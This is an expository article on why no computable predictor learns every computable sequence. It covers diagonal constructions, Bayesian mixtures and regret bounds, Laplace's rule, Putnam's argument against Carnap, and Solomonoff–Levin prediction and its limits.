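# Why no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence

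## Sequences, predictors and what it means to succeed

Sequence prediction is the problem of forecasting the next term of a sequence from earlier terms, such as tomorrow's weather or price from past records. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of induction all study it. The theory mostly deals with sequences of the bits 0 and 1, and asks which methods succeed in the long run. Its central negative result is that every prediction method a computer can carry out fails on some sequence that a program can produce. The program can run the method at each step and output the bit to which the method gives the lower probability.

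Suppose a program reads bits one at a time and has so far received 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0. A person who notices that the runs of 1s grow by one each time would sensibly predict that the next bit is 1. But a sequence that starts the same way and then continues with 0s forever is just as regular, and so are infinitely many others. Since no finite number of bits determines which of these sequences the program is reading, a fair standard of success has to allow early mistakes and depend on how well the predictor does later.

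### Computable sequences and predictors

A *computable sequence* is an infinite sequence of bits that some program writes out one after another. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that the output tape is one-way, so the program can never take a bit back. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave 010101… and the growing runs of 1s as his first two examples of sequences that a machine can compute. A machine with four states can write 010101… by printing a 0 and stepping right, stepping right again, printing a 1 and stepping right, then stepping right again and starting over. The binary digits of π also form a computable sequence, although they have no visible pattern.

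There are only countably many computable sequences, meaning that they can be put in a single numbered list. Turing showed this by encoding each machine's table of instructions, which is a finite text, as a whole number. Each computable sequence has at least one such number, and no number belongs to two sequences. The set of all infinite bit sequences is uncountable, so almost all of them are not computable, and an infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero of being computable.

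The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence, or of anything else that a program can produce, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, because a program of fixed length, written in one language, can run any program written in the other.

A *predictor* is a rule that takes the bits seen so far, called the history, and gives either a guess at the next bit or a probability that it is 1. A probability carries more information, and anyone who wants a guess can take the more probable bit. A *total predictor* is a computable predictor that gives an answer on every finite history, including histories that never come up. A *partial predictor* is a program that may run forever on some histories. For example, a program might search an infinite list of candidate sequences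 for one that matches the history, then give that sequence's next bit. If no sequence matches, the search never ends. Someone waiting for an answer cannot in general tell whether the program will ever give one.

A probabilistic predictor also determines the probability of every longer string of data. A *probability measure* μ on sequences gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of x is the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1. Conditioning μ on the history x gives a predictor, which assigns probability μ(x1) / μ(x) to the next bit being 1.

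Conversely, multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities gives a measure. For example, suppose a predictor gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to another 1 after n bits, of which k were 1s. On the string 011, it gives 1/2 to the opening 0, 1/3 to the first 1 and 2/4 to the second, so its measure assigns 011 the probability 1/12. The string 01 has probability 1/6, and dividing 1/12 by 1/6 recovers the 1/2 that the predictor gave at the last step. A hypothesis about where data come from and a method for predicting them are thus the same kind of mathematical object. The only exception is that a measure makes no prediction about the next bit if it gave probability 0 to the bits seen so far, because that would require dividing by zero.

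A single sequence can also be treated as a measure, one that assigns probability 1 to each of the sequence's initial segments. A measure μ is computable if a program can compute μ(x) for any string x to any requested precision. The measure for a single sequence is computable exactly when the sequence is.

### Standards of success

A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong predictions on it. A partial predictor may also fail to answer, but only finitely many times. Legg's definition requires that the mistakes eventually stop, but not that anyone can tell when they have.

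Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025), also uses a more lenient standard. A predictor *weakly learns* a sequence if its share of wrong or missing predictions tends to zero. His example is a predictor that always guesses 0, applied to a sequence with 1s in places 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on and 0s everywhere else. It makes seven mistakes in the first million bits. It never stops making mistakes, so it does not learn the sequence, but it weakly learns it because its error rate tends to zero.

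For predictors that give probabilities, a natural requirement is that the probability of the actual next bit should converge to 1. This implies learning, because once the probability of the correct bit stays above one half, all the guesses derived from it are correct. It is also stricter than learning, because a predictor that gives the correct bit a probability of 0.51 at every step always guesses correctly, but its probabilities never approach 1. If the source is random, the predictor's probabilities should converge to the true ones.

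Convergence describes a predictor's behavior only in the limit. The errors it makes along the way are usually scored with *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and infinite for 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a string x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ is the predictor's measure. The *regret* of one predictor relative to another is its total loss minus the other's on the same string.

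### Averaging over a list of hypotheses

Someone with several hypotheses and no way to choose among them can average them. A *mixture* takes a countable list of measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, gives each a positive prior weight w₁, w₂, w₃, … with the weights adding up to 1, and forms

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Conditioning ξ on the history gives a predictor whose forecast at each step is a weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts. Each new bit raises the weight of the hypotheses that gave it a high probability.

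The mixture never does much worse than any hypothesis on its list, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves this in a few lines. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as the single term wᵢμᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The left side is the total loss of the mixture, and −log₂ μᵢ(x) is the total loss of hypothesis i. The regret is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 10 bits on any string, however long. The proof requires no assumption about where the string came from.

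The penalty is also small for long lists. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, suggests the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) as an example, and with these the penalty for the thousandth hypothesis is just under 20 bits.

Suppose the list holds two hypotheses: "the sequence is 010101…", with weight 1/1024, and "the bits are fair coin flips", with the rest. If the sequence is 010101…, the mixture at first gives the correct bit a probability barely above one half. Each alternating bit doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. After ten bits the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and the mixture has lost about 9 of the 10 bits it can lose, so its total loss on all later bits is at most about one bit. After twenty bits it gives the next correct bit a probability of about 0.9995.

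The same reasoning shows that a mixture converges on any individual sequence in its list. The hypothesis that puts all its probability on that sequence has no loss there, so the mixture's losses over all time total at most −log₂ wᵢ. Because the losses are non-negative and their sum is finite, they tend to zero, and the probability the mixture gives to the correct next symbol tends to 1. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss, so with a prior weight of 1/1024 the mixture guesses wrongly at most ten times. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also states that the amounts by which the successive probabilities fall short of 1 add up to at most ln(1/wᵢ), which is about 6.9 for this weight.

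For random sources, the corresponding result is the *Bayesian consistency theorem*. If the data come from a measure μ on the list, then with μ-probability 1 the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Their theorem requires the mixture to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. Any μ on the list meets this condition because ξ(x) is always at least a fixed fraction of μ(x). The source's statistics may change over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the source may even include other agents that are themselves learning.

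### When the truth is not on the list

The theorem does require that the true environment be among the hypotheses, or at least that the mixture cover it in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins. A learning problem is *realizable* if the prior gives positive weight to the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that realizability is a technical convenience in ordinary Bayesian work. Game theorists call the same property a *grain of truth*, and it is hard to secure in games because the agents being predicted are also making predictions.

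Without realizability, the regret bound still holds, but the mixture can fail in other ways. Suppose the list holds only two coins, with equal weights, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two thirds, and the real coin is fair. The odds between the two hypotheses depend only on the lead of heads over tails. Over an endless run of fair flips, that lead changes sign infinitely often and grows beyond any limit in both directions. The mixture therefore keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near certainty in the other, while its regret relative to either never exceeds one bit. Demski and Garrabrant add that forecasts may fail to match observed frequencies and that estimates of a mean may be arbitrarily bad.

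Failure is possible but not inevitable in such cases. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, simulates two forecasters who watch the same coin and initially give heads probabilities of about 0.11 and 0.89. The coin's true rate is 0.65. Both forecasters spread their prior smoothly over all possible rates, so each gives probability zero to a rate of exactly 0.65, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply. After 600 flips, their forecasts are still only about one percentage point apart and close to the truth, as a different theorem guarantees.

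Low regret is also not the same as convergence. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture is not guaranteed to converge on a sequence whenever some predictor on the list does. The general guarantee, which holds for every sequence, is only that the mixture's extra loss stays bounded.

### Why no program can list the total predictors

A list of every computable hypothesis would avoid leaving the truth out. There are only countably many such hypotheses, so the list exists, and so does the mixture over it. But to calculate the mixture in this way, a program would have to produce the list, and a classic argument from computability theory shows that no program can.

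Suppose that a program printed a list p₁, p₂, p₃, … of programs, each of which computes a total function on the whole numbers, meaning one that returns a value for every input. Let g(k) be the output of pₖ on the input k, plus 1. We can compute g(k) by running the listing program until it prints pₖ, running pₖ on k, and adding 1. Each of these steps finishes, so g is total and computable. But g differs from every pₖ at the input k, so no program on the list computes g, and any computable list of total functions therefore leaves out a total computable function. The same argument applies to total predictors if we number the finite histories and let a new predictor answer the k-th history with the opposite of the k-th listed predictor's guess.

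A program can list *all* programs, for instance in order of length, but the list includes programs that run forever on some inputs, and no program can filter them out. Turing encountered this problem in 1936. A careless version of the argument above seems to prove, falsely, that the computable sequences are uncountable, and he traced the error to the assumption that a machine could list them.

To show that none can, he supposed that some machine could test any program and report whether it goes on printing bits for ever. He then described a second machine that tests all programs in order and prints the R-th bit of the output of the R-th program to pass. Every test finishes, so this second machine prints for ever and must itself pass. But when it reaches its own program, it must compute the bit that it is about to print. To do so it must simulate itself up to that same point, where it meets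 the same instruction again, so it never prints the bit. This contradicts its having passed the test, so the testing machine cannot exist.

The argument does not apply to partial functions. If pₖ runs forever on the input k, then g(k) has no value either, and g can be on the list without contradiction. Probability measures present the same difficulty as total functions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that no algorithm determines which programs compute a probability measure. The mixture over all computable measures is well defined, and every bound above applies to it, but its definition does not give a program for computing it.

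## How to build a sequence that defeats a given predictor

No program can calculate the mixture over all computable hypotheses by first listing them, and no other program can predict every computable sequence either. A short procedure turns any total predictor into a program for a computable sequence on which that predictor fails. The procedure needs only the predictor's answers, so it works however the predictor arrives at them.

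### The construction

Let p be a total predictor that guesses the next bit. The procedure keeps a record of the bits written so far, which starts out empty, and repeats these steps:

1. Run p on the record to get its guess.
2. Write the opposite bit.
3. Add that bit to the record and return to step 1.

In symbols, x₁ = 1 − p(empty history), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on. The result is the *diagonal sequence* of p. If p always guesses 0, its diagonal sequence is 1111…. If p guesses 0 at the start and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, its diagonal sequence is 101010….

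Legg proves that the sequence is computable and that p gets every bit of it wrong. The sequence is computable because p is total, so step 1 always finishes and the procedure always produces a next bit. When p is then given the sequence to predict, its input at each point is the same history on which the procedure ran it. Since p is a fixed program, it returns the same guess as before, and the next bit is the opposite of that guess. Guessing by coin flips would get about half the bits right.

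The proof requires p to be total. If p were partial and ran forever on one of the records, the procedure would never finish that step and would write only a finite string.

For a given p, there is just one sequence on which every guess is wrong, but there are many others that p never learns. *Sequential-Innovation Reducibility and the Innovation Spectrum* (Leshem, 2026) records a predictor's errors as a second sequence, with a 1 for each wrong guess and a 0 for each right one. Running p and flipping its guess at each 1 recovers the original bits, so sequences and error records correspond one to one. The record 1111… belongs to the diagonal sequence, and 0000… to the only sequence that p predicts without a mistake. A record with a 1 in every tenth place belongs to a computable sequence on which p is right nine times in ten but never stops making mistakes.

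The same correspondence holds for finite strings. Of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, p gets all ten bits wrong on one string and exactly five wrong on 252. These counts are the same for every deterministic predictor, so every such predictor averages five errors across all 1,024 strings. One predictor can therefore do better than another on some strings only if it does worse on others.

### Laplace's rule

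The earlier rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k of the n bits so far were 1s, is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. Because it gives probabilities, the procedure now writes the less likely bit. It writes 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

| Bits so far | Forecast for a 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 0 |
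| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 3/6 = 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The alternation never ends. After 2m bits, half of them 1s, the forecast is (m + 1)/(2m + 2), which equals one half, so the procedure writes 0. The next forecast is (m + 1)/(2m + 3), slightly below one half, so the procedure writes 1. The numbers of 0s and 1s are then equal again.

Laplace's rule cannot predict the simple sequence 010101… because it uses only the number of 1s and ignores their order. Its forecasts approach 1/2, the overall share of 1s. Over the first hundred bits, its log loss is about 103 bits, three more than if it had given every bit probability 1/2. The mixture of "010101…" and "fair coin flips" in the earlier example has a total log loss of at most ten bits on the whole infinite sequence.

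### Predictors that give probabilities

In the general case, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most one half, and the procedure picks a bit with such a probability as the next in the sequence. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step and at least n bits over the first n steps. A predictor that computes the sequence has no loss, so the regret relative to it has no upper limit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced an argument of this kind in 1963, and Sterkenburg restates it in nearly this form in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

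Unbounded loss also explains why a computable mixture always omits some computable sequence. If the mixture's diagonal sequence were on its list with weight 1/1024, the mixture's total loss on that sequence could not exceed 10 bits. But the loss reaches at least 11 bits by the eleventh step, so the sequence must be missing from the list, however long the list is.

This proof has a gap because the procedure must determine which bit has probability at most one half. With Laplace's rule, this only requires comparing fractions. In general, though, a program can only approximate a computable probability, which may have no exact finite form. If the probability is exactly one half, an approximation may show that it is within a thousandth or a millionth of one half, but no approximation rules out a value slightly above or below. As *Inequality tests in real number computation* explains, confirming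 that two such numbers are equal would require checking an infinite amount of information. A procedure that must determine which side of one half the forecast is on before continuing may therefore run forever.

A contrived predictor shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a computable forecast exceeds 1/2. Suppose the forecast is 1/2 + 1/2ˢ if a chosen program halts after exactly s steps, and 1/2 if it never halts. This forecast is computable, because running the program for k steps is enough to approximate it to within 1/2ᵏ. But an algorithm that could decide whether every such forecast exceeds 1/2 could also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

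Comparing a forecast exactly with one half may never finish, so the construction uses a fraction close to the forecast instead, since comparing fractions always finishes. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) computes a fraction within 1/8 of the forecast probability of a 1, then writes 1 if the fraction is at most one half and 0 otherwise. The forecast probability of the chosen bit is then at most 5/8, so the predictor loses at least log₂(8/5), or about 0.68 bits, per step instead of a full bit. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) approximates the forecast to within 1/6 and measures the expected error rate of random guesses made with the forecast probabilities. That rate is at least one third, whereas exact comparison would have guaranteed at least one half.

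*Predictability and Randomness* (Schubert, 1977) avoids most of this shortfall by letting the tolerance shrink from step to step. The procedure computes ever tighter bounds on the probabilities of both bits until it confirms that one bit's probability is below a threshold, and then writes that bit. The thresholds for successive steps are 1, 0.71, 0.59, 0.55 and so on, approaching one half from above. Since the two probabilities cannot both exceed one half, the procedure always finds such a bit. The loss falls short of a full bit by less than 1 at the first step, less than 1/2 at the second, less than 1/4 at the third, and so on. These shortfalls add up to less than 2, so the total loss over n bits exceeds n − 2.

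With either remedy, we can no longer guarantee that every guess is wrong. The chosen bit may have a true probability slightly above one half, in which case guessing the more probable bit would be correct. But the probability of the correct bit cannot converge to 1, and the total loss still grows without limit.

Suwandi uses the construction to show that no single computable predictor stays close to a mixture that gives positive weight to every computable sequence. The mixture gives some weight w to the predictor's diagonal sequence, so if the data come from the mixture, the predictor's expected total loss after n bits exceeds the mixture's by at least 0.68wn − 1 bits. For w = 1/1024, the excess is at least 661 bits after a million bits of data. Suwandi notes that the result does not rule out using a different computable predictor for each length of data.

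### How complex the sequence is

A sequence that defeats a sophisticated predictor might be expected to be very intricate. But its program consists only of the predictor's program and a fixed wrapper that calls it, flips the answer and keeps the record. The wrapper is the same for every predictor. Starting from the shortest program for p, Legg concludes that

K(diagonal sequence of p) ≤ K(p) + c,

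where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the constant c does not depend on p. If the shortest program for p has a million bits and the wrapper has 500, the sequence has complexity at most 1,000,500. The wrapper also adds little running time, since it calls the predictor once for each bit.

The bound is only an upper bound, so the diagonal sequence may be far simpler than the predictor. For example, a predictor might guess 0 whenever the history contains only 1s and run a very complicated computation on all other histories. Its diagonal sequence is 1111…, on which the complicated computation never runs.

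### Each predictor has its own bad sequence

The construction proves that for every total predictor there is a computable sequence that defeats it. No single computable sequence defeats every total predictor, because each one can be predicted perfectly. Given a program for a sequence, Legg builds a predictor that counts the bits in the history, runs the program until it has written one bit more, and returns that last bit. The predictor's complexity exceeds that of the sequence by at most another constant, so a perfect predictor for the diagonal sequence of p need be only slightly more complex than p.

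Conversely, if some total computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on a sequence, the sequence is computable, because a program can store the bits up to the last error and compute the later ones by running the predictor. As Leshem puts it in the paper on innovation, a sequence is computable exactly when some total computable predictor makes finitely many errors on it, so the sequences that defeat every such predictor are exactly the uncomputable ones.

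A single computable sequence can defeat infinitely many predictors if a program can list them. If the list is p₁, p₂, p₃, …, the procedure takes the predictors in the order p₁; p₁, p₂; p₁, p₂, p₃; and so on, and at each step writes the opposite of the current predictor's guess. Each predictor gets infinitely many turns, so each makes infinitely many errors. If a program could list all total predictors, this sequence would be computable and would defeat them all. But every computable sequence has a total predictor that guesses each term correctly, so this contradiction gives a second proof that no program can list all total predictors.

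In the superpredictor paper, Leshem proves a stronger result for the primitive recursive predictors, roughly those that use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. A program can list all of these predictors. The procedure builds the sequence in blocks. For the k-th block, it searches for a string of k³ bits on which each of the first k predictors gets half the bits wrong, to within k² errors. In the tenth block, each of the first ten predictors therefore makes between 400 and 600 errors in 1,000 bits. The search always succeeds because, for each predictor, strings and error records correspond one to one. A predictor's errors on a random string are therefore distributed like heads in fair coin flips, and most strings qualify. The resulting sequence is computable, and every primitive recursive predictor has an error rate on it that tends to one half. A perfect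 predictor for the sequence exists, but it is not primitive recursive.

### Patching the predictor

The diagonal sequence that defeats a predictor p is computable, so we can construct a new predictor q that predicts it correctly. At each step, q checks whether the history so far agrees with this sequence. If it does, q predicts the sequence's next bit, and otherwise it gives the same answer as p. The new predictor is total and makes no errors on the sequence that defeats p.

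But q has a diagonal sequence too, and its first bit differs from that of the old one. From then on the history never matches the stored sequence, so q makes the same prediction as p and is wrong every time. If p is Laplace's rule, the old diagonal sequence is 010101… and the new one is 10 followed by 010101…. The patch fixes only the old sequence, and q still gets every bit wrong when 10 is added to the front of it.

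A better patch would improve the method itself. Suppose the predictor keeps separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, and applies Laplace's formula to whichever count fits the current bit. It soon gives each correct next bit of 010101… a probability close to 1, with or without extra bits at the front. Its diagonal sequence, if the procedure again writes 0 at ties, is 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. The bits that follow 0s in this sequence run 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and so do the bits that follow 1s, so each count fails in the same way the single count did. Looking back two bits instead of one would solve this, but the procedure would then produce another sequence that defeats the new predictor. Even a program that kept making such improvements forever would be a total predictor if it always gave an answer, so it too would have a diagonal sequence.

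## Putnam's argument and Solomonoff's way around it

Putnam aimed his 1963 argument at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to turn inductive reasoning into a branch of logic. Carnap was looking for a function that takes a hypothesis and evidence and returns a number, the *degree of confirmation* that the evidence gives the hypothesis. He assigned a probability to every sentence of a simple formal language and then conditioned on the evidence. If the hypothesis is "the next object is red" and the evidence is a record of which earlier objects were red, such a function is a predictor for a sequence in which 1 stands for red and 0 for not red.

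### Two incompatible conditions

Putnam held that an adequate degree of confirmation must meet two conditions, which Sterkenburg restates in the paper on Putnam's argument. The *detection condition* requires that, if objects follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next object continues the pattern eventually rises above one half and stays there. Putnam reasoned that scientists would eventually notice any such pattern, so a formal account of their reasoning must also detect it.

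The *computability condition* requires that someone could work out the probabilities. Later authors often require a program that computes them. Putnam required only that, at any point in a computable pattern, a program can find a number m such that, if the next m objects fit the pattern, the probability that one more will fit exceeds one half.

The contradiction is immediate under the stronger version, because the function never detects its own diagonal sequence. Putnam's original proof also covers the weaker version. It extends a pattern until the function gives the continuation a probability above one half, breaks the pattern there, and starts again.

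In a radio lecture, Putnam applied the result to machines. If there were a fixed, correct degree of confirmation, a computer that used it would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. His proof rules out such a machine, because every candidate misses some pattern that another machine could detect. He also disliked the idea's picture of science, in which a computer with all the observations would make the best predictions without ever forming a theory, so that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He thought Carnap's view implied this, but did not accuse Carnap of believing it.

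### Carnap's reply

Carnap first pointed out that his published systems treat objects as unordered, so they cannot express a pattern that depends on position. But he accepted elsewhere that a full account would have to deal with order, so this reply only postponed the problem.

Carnap's other reply was that some patterns do not deserve attention. Putnam's example was the law that the prime-numbered places are red. If no other places are red, and 1 stands for red, the sequence begins 0110101000101. Laplace's rule never learns this law, because the primes thin out and the rule's forecast for red tends to zero, even at prime places. Carnap did not count this as a fault, since "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He wanted to consider only *laws of finite span*, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before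 it. The prime law has no finite span, because the gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long. However many symbols are considered, a run of that many 0s is sometimes followed by another 0 and sometimes by a 1.

Carnap's restriction removes the contradiction. A deterministic law of span k is a table giving the next bit for each of the 2ᵏ possible windows, so a program can list all these laws and compute a mixture over them. But the restriction excludes a lot, because every sequence that obeys such a law eventually repeats itself. Even Turing's sequence of growing runs of 1s is ruled out, though most people see its pattern at a glance. Putnam had already argued, when he introduced the prime law, that existing scientific methods could establish it, so an adequate account of those methods must be able to do so too. He seems to be right. A physicist might never think of the prime law unprompted,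 but one who had seen it hold at a million places would be unlikely to keep ignoring it.

### The hypothetico-deductive method

Failing to meet the two conditions would not count against Carnap's method if no method could meet them. Putnam therefore offered one that he thought did, the *hypothetico-deductive method*. Scientists propose hypotheses, deduce predictions from them and discard the hypotheses whose predictions fail. In Putnam's version, the scientist always predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far.

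Suppose the line is "always 0", then "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0", then "1 at the prime places", and the data follow the prime law. "Always 0" gets the first bit right and the second wrong. The alternating hypothesis fits 01 but wrongly predicts 0 for the third bit. From then on the scientist uses the prime law and makes no more mistakes. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one hypothesis, so if the true one is k-th in line from the start, the scientist makes at most k − 1 mistakes.

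This guarantee depends on someone proposing the true hypothesis. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour criticized this part of Putnam's argument in 1994, and Sterkenburg develops their criticism. If a program supplies the hypotheses, and always has one that fits the data, then the program and the method together form a total predictor. That predictor has a diagonal sequence, which must be missing from the program's hypotheses. If the hypotheses include every computable sequence, no program can generate them, and the method relies on uncomputable outside help. Putnam conceded that any method whose predictions depend only on past observations has the same defect as Carnap's, and he considered it a merit of his own method that its predictions also depend on what people propose. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked why Carnap should not have the same help.

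Sterkenburg answers by distinguishing a method from an *architecture*, a recipe for building methods. The hypothetico-deductive architecture is universal in the sense that, for each computable sequence, some computable way of filling in the line of hypotheses leads to success. But the Bayesian architecture is universal in the same sense, because for each computable sequence, some computable mixture includes it. Putnam also wanted scientists to try simpler hypotheses first, and a mixture can imitate this by giving simpler hypotheses more prior weight. Neither architecture yields a single computable method that learns every computable sequence. Putnam's argument therefore applies to all computable methods and gives no special reason to reject Carnap's.

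### Programs that may stop producing output

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, independently worked on the same problem. In a 1964 paper, he asked, in Carnap's terms, how strongly a long sequence of symbols confirms the hypothesis that a given symbol comes next. He wanted a predictor at least as good as any other anyone might propose. One of his candidates was the mixture over all computable measures, which meets the detection condition. No program can compute this mixture, as Solomonoff noted, because every computable mixture omits some computable sequence and this one omits none.

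Another of his ideas led to a different predictor, which Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made precise around 1970. It starts from machines that read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits, never changing a bit once it is written. If the input comes from fair coin flips, each machine determines a probability that its output begins with any given string. A machine that copies its input makes all strings of the same length equally likely. A machine that reads two bits at a time and writes 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise, produces the same probabilities as a coin that lands 1 a quarter of the time. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin showed that every computable measure arises from some machine in this way.

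Some machines stop writing. Consider one that reads a single bit. If the bit is 0, it writes 0s forever, and if the bit is 1, it writes a single 1 and then runs forever without writing anything more. Its output begins with 1 with probability 1/2, but it begins with 10 or 11 with probability zero. In a probability measure, the probabilities of 10 and 11 would have to add up to the probability of 1. Here half of the total probability has leaked away. A *semi-measure* ν allows such leaks and requires only that

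ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1),

with the empty string having probability at most 1.

For any machine of this kind, ν is *semi-computable*, meaning that a program can approximate ν(x) from below. The program runs the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Whenever it finds an n-bit input that makes the machine write x, and no shorter beginning of that input does so, it adds 2⁻ⁿ to a running total. The total never falls and converges to ν(x). But we cannot tell how close the total is to ν(x), because an input that has produced nothing so far may still produce x later.

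Allowing leaks makes it possible to list all the hypotheses. To list only the machines that keep writing, a program would have to identify the ones that stop, which no program can do. If the list may include machines that stop, a program can go through all the machines in order without checking them. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg compares this with the move from total to partial functions, which blocks the diagonal argument in the same way.

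With such a list, we can build a *universal machine*. It first reads the number of a machine, in a code that shows where the number ends, and then treats the rest of its input as that machine's input. Let M(x) be the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when its input is random. If the code for some machine has 10 bits, coin flips produce it with probability 1/1024, so

M(x) ≥ ν(x)/1024

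for that machine's semi-measure ν and every string x. M is thus a mixture over all the semi-computable semi-measures. Since the universal machine is itself a machine of the same kind, M also belongs to the class over which it averages, unlike the mixture over all computable measures.

### What Solomonoff's predictor achieves

After the history x, the *Solomonoff–Levin predictor* assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to a 1 and M(x0)/M(x) to a 0. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and one can read the remainder as the probability that the sequence ends after x.

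Suppose the universal machine writes out an infinite sequence after reading a program of ℓ bits. Random input begins with that program with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M gives every initial segment of the sequence at least this probability. By the same reasoning as for any mixture, the predictor's total log loss is at most ℓ bits, and its probability for the correct next bit converges to 1. Each wrong guess still adds at least one bit to the loss, because the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to at most 1. If the shortest program for Putnam's prime law has 500 bits, the predictor makes at most 500 wrong guesses on it, although the last may come very late. The detection condition holds for every computable sequence, and sequences with shorter programs have smaller bounds.

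For random sources, Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error in 1978. Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ that has weight w in M. At each step, let p₀ and p₁ be the true probabilities of the next bit, and let q₀ and q₁ be the forecasts. If we measure the error at that step by

(√p₀ − √q₀)² + (√p₁ − √q₁)²,

then the expected sum of the errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most ln(1/w). Sterkenburg derives this from the mixture bound. The error at any step is at most the predictor's expected extra log loss at that step, in units of the natural logarithm, and the extra losses add up to at most ln(1/w).

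If the source is a fair coin with weight 1/1024, the errors add up to less than 7 on average. A forecast of 0.6 for one bit and 0.4 for the other has an error of about 0.01, so we should expect fewer than 700 of them over an endless run of flips. Because the expected sum is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

All this assumes that a computable process generates the data, which may be false. Sterkenburg considers another reading, in which the items in the mixture are rival predictors instead of hypotheses about the world. On any sequence, the Solomonoff–Levin predictor's total loss exceeds each rival's by at most a constant. Hans Reichenbach had defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds if any method does. If the semi-computable semi-measures represented all possible prediction methods, the Solomonoff–Levin predictor would be the universal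 method that Putnam had ruled out.

### Why the escape is incomplete

A program can approximate both M(x1) and M(x) from below, but the forecast is their ratio, M(x1)/M(x), which may rise or fall as the approximations improve. Suppose the current approximations are 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), which gives a forecast of 0.5. The program then finds inputs that produce x0, with total probability 0.04, and the forecast drops to 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. Later it finds inputs that produce x1, with total probability 0.06, and the forecast rises to 0.08/0.14, or about 0.57. The approximations converge, so the forecast is *limit-computable*, but nobody can tell at any stage whether the current value is too high or too low.

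Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof using Putnam's original strategy.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a program could approximate the forecasts from below. Then whenever the forecast for a 1 exceeds one half, the program would eventually confirm it. The sequence 1111… is computable, so the forecast for another 1 converges to 1 and exceeds one half after some number of ones. We run the approximations for all lengths in parallel until one confirms a forecast above one half, say for length n₀. We then write n₀ ones followed by a 0.

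The sequence that continues this string with 1s forever is also computable, so the forecast for a 1 must eventually rise above one half again. We search as before for a suitable n₁, then write n₁ ones and another 0. Repeating this forever produces a sequence of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. Every search finishes, so the sequence is computable. But each 0 comes when the forecast for a 1 is above one half, so the probability of the correct bit falls below one half infinitely often. This contradicts the predictor's convergence on every computable sequence, so its forecasts cannot be semi-computable.

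The proof waits for the forecast to rise above one half because an approximation from below can confirm this, but can never confirm that a forecast is below one half. The predictor need not be wrong often. If the runs of 1s are long, most of its guesses may be right, but it still fails the detection condition, which requires the probability of the correct bit to stay above one half from some point on.

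Solomonoff proposed removing the leaks by dividing the two forecasts by their sum at each step, so that they add up to 1. This does not solve the problem, because according to Leike and Hutter's results, the resulting measure is also only limit-computable.

### Oracles and higher levels

Perhaps we should count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. The Solomonoff–Levin predictor would then qualify, but it would no longer be the best.

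A *halting oracle* is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The functions that a program can compute with this oracle are exactly the limit-computable ones, which include the Solomonoff–Levin forecasts to any precision. Such a program can therefore run the ordinary diagonal construction on these forecasts. It can generate the resulting sequence and predict it perfectly, but no ordinary program can generate it, because the Solomonoff–Levin predictor succeeds on every sequence that ordinary programs generate.

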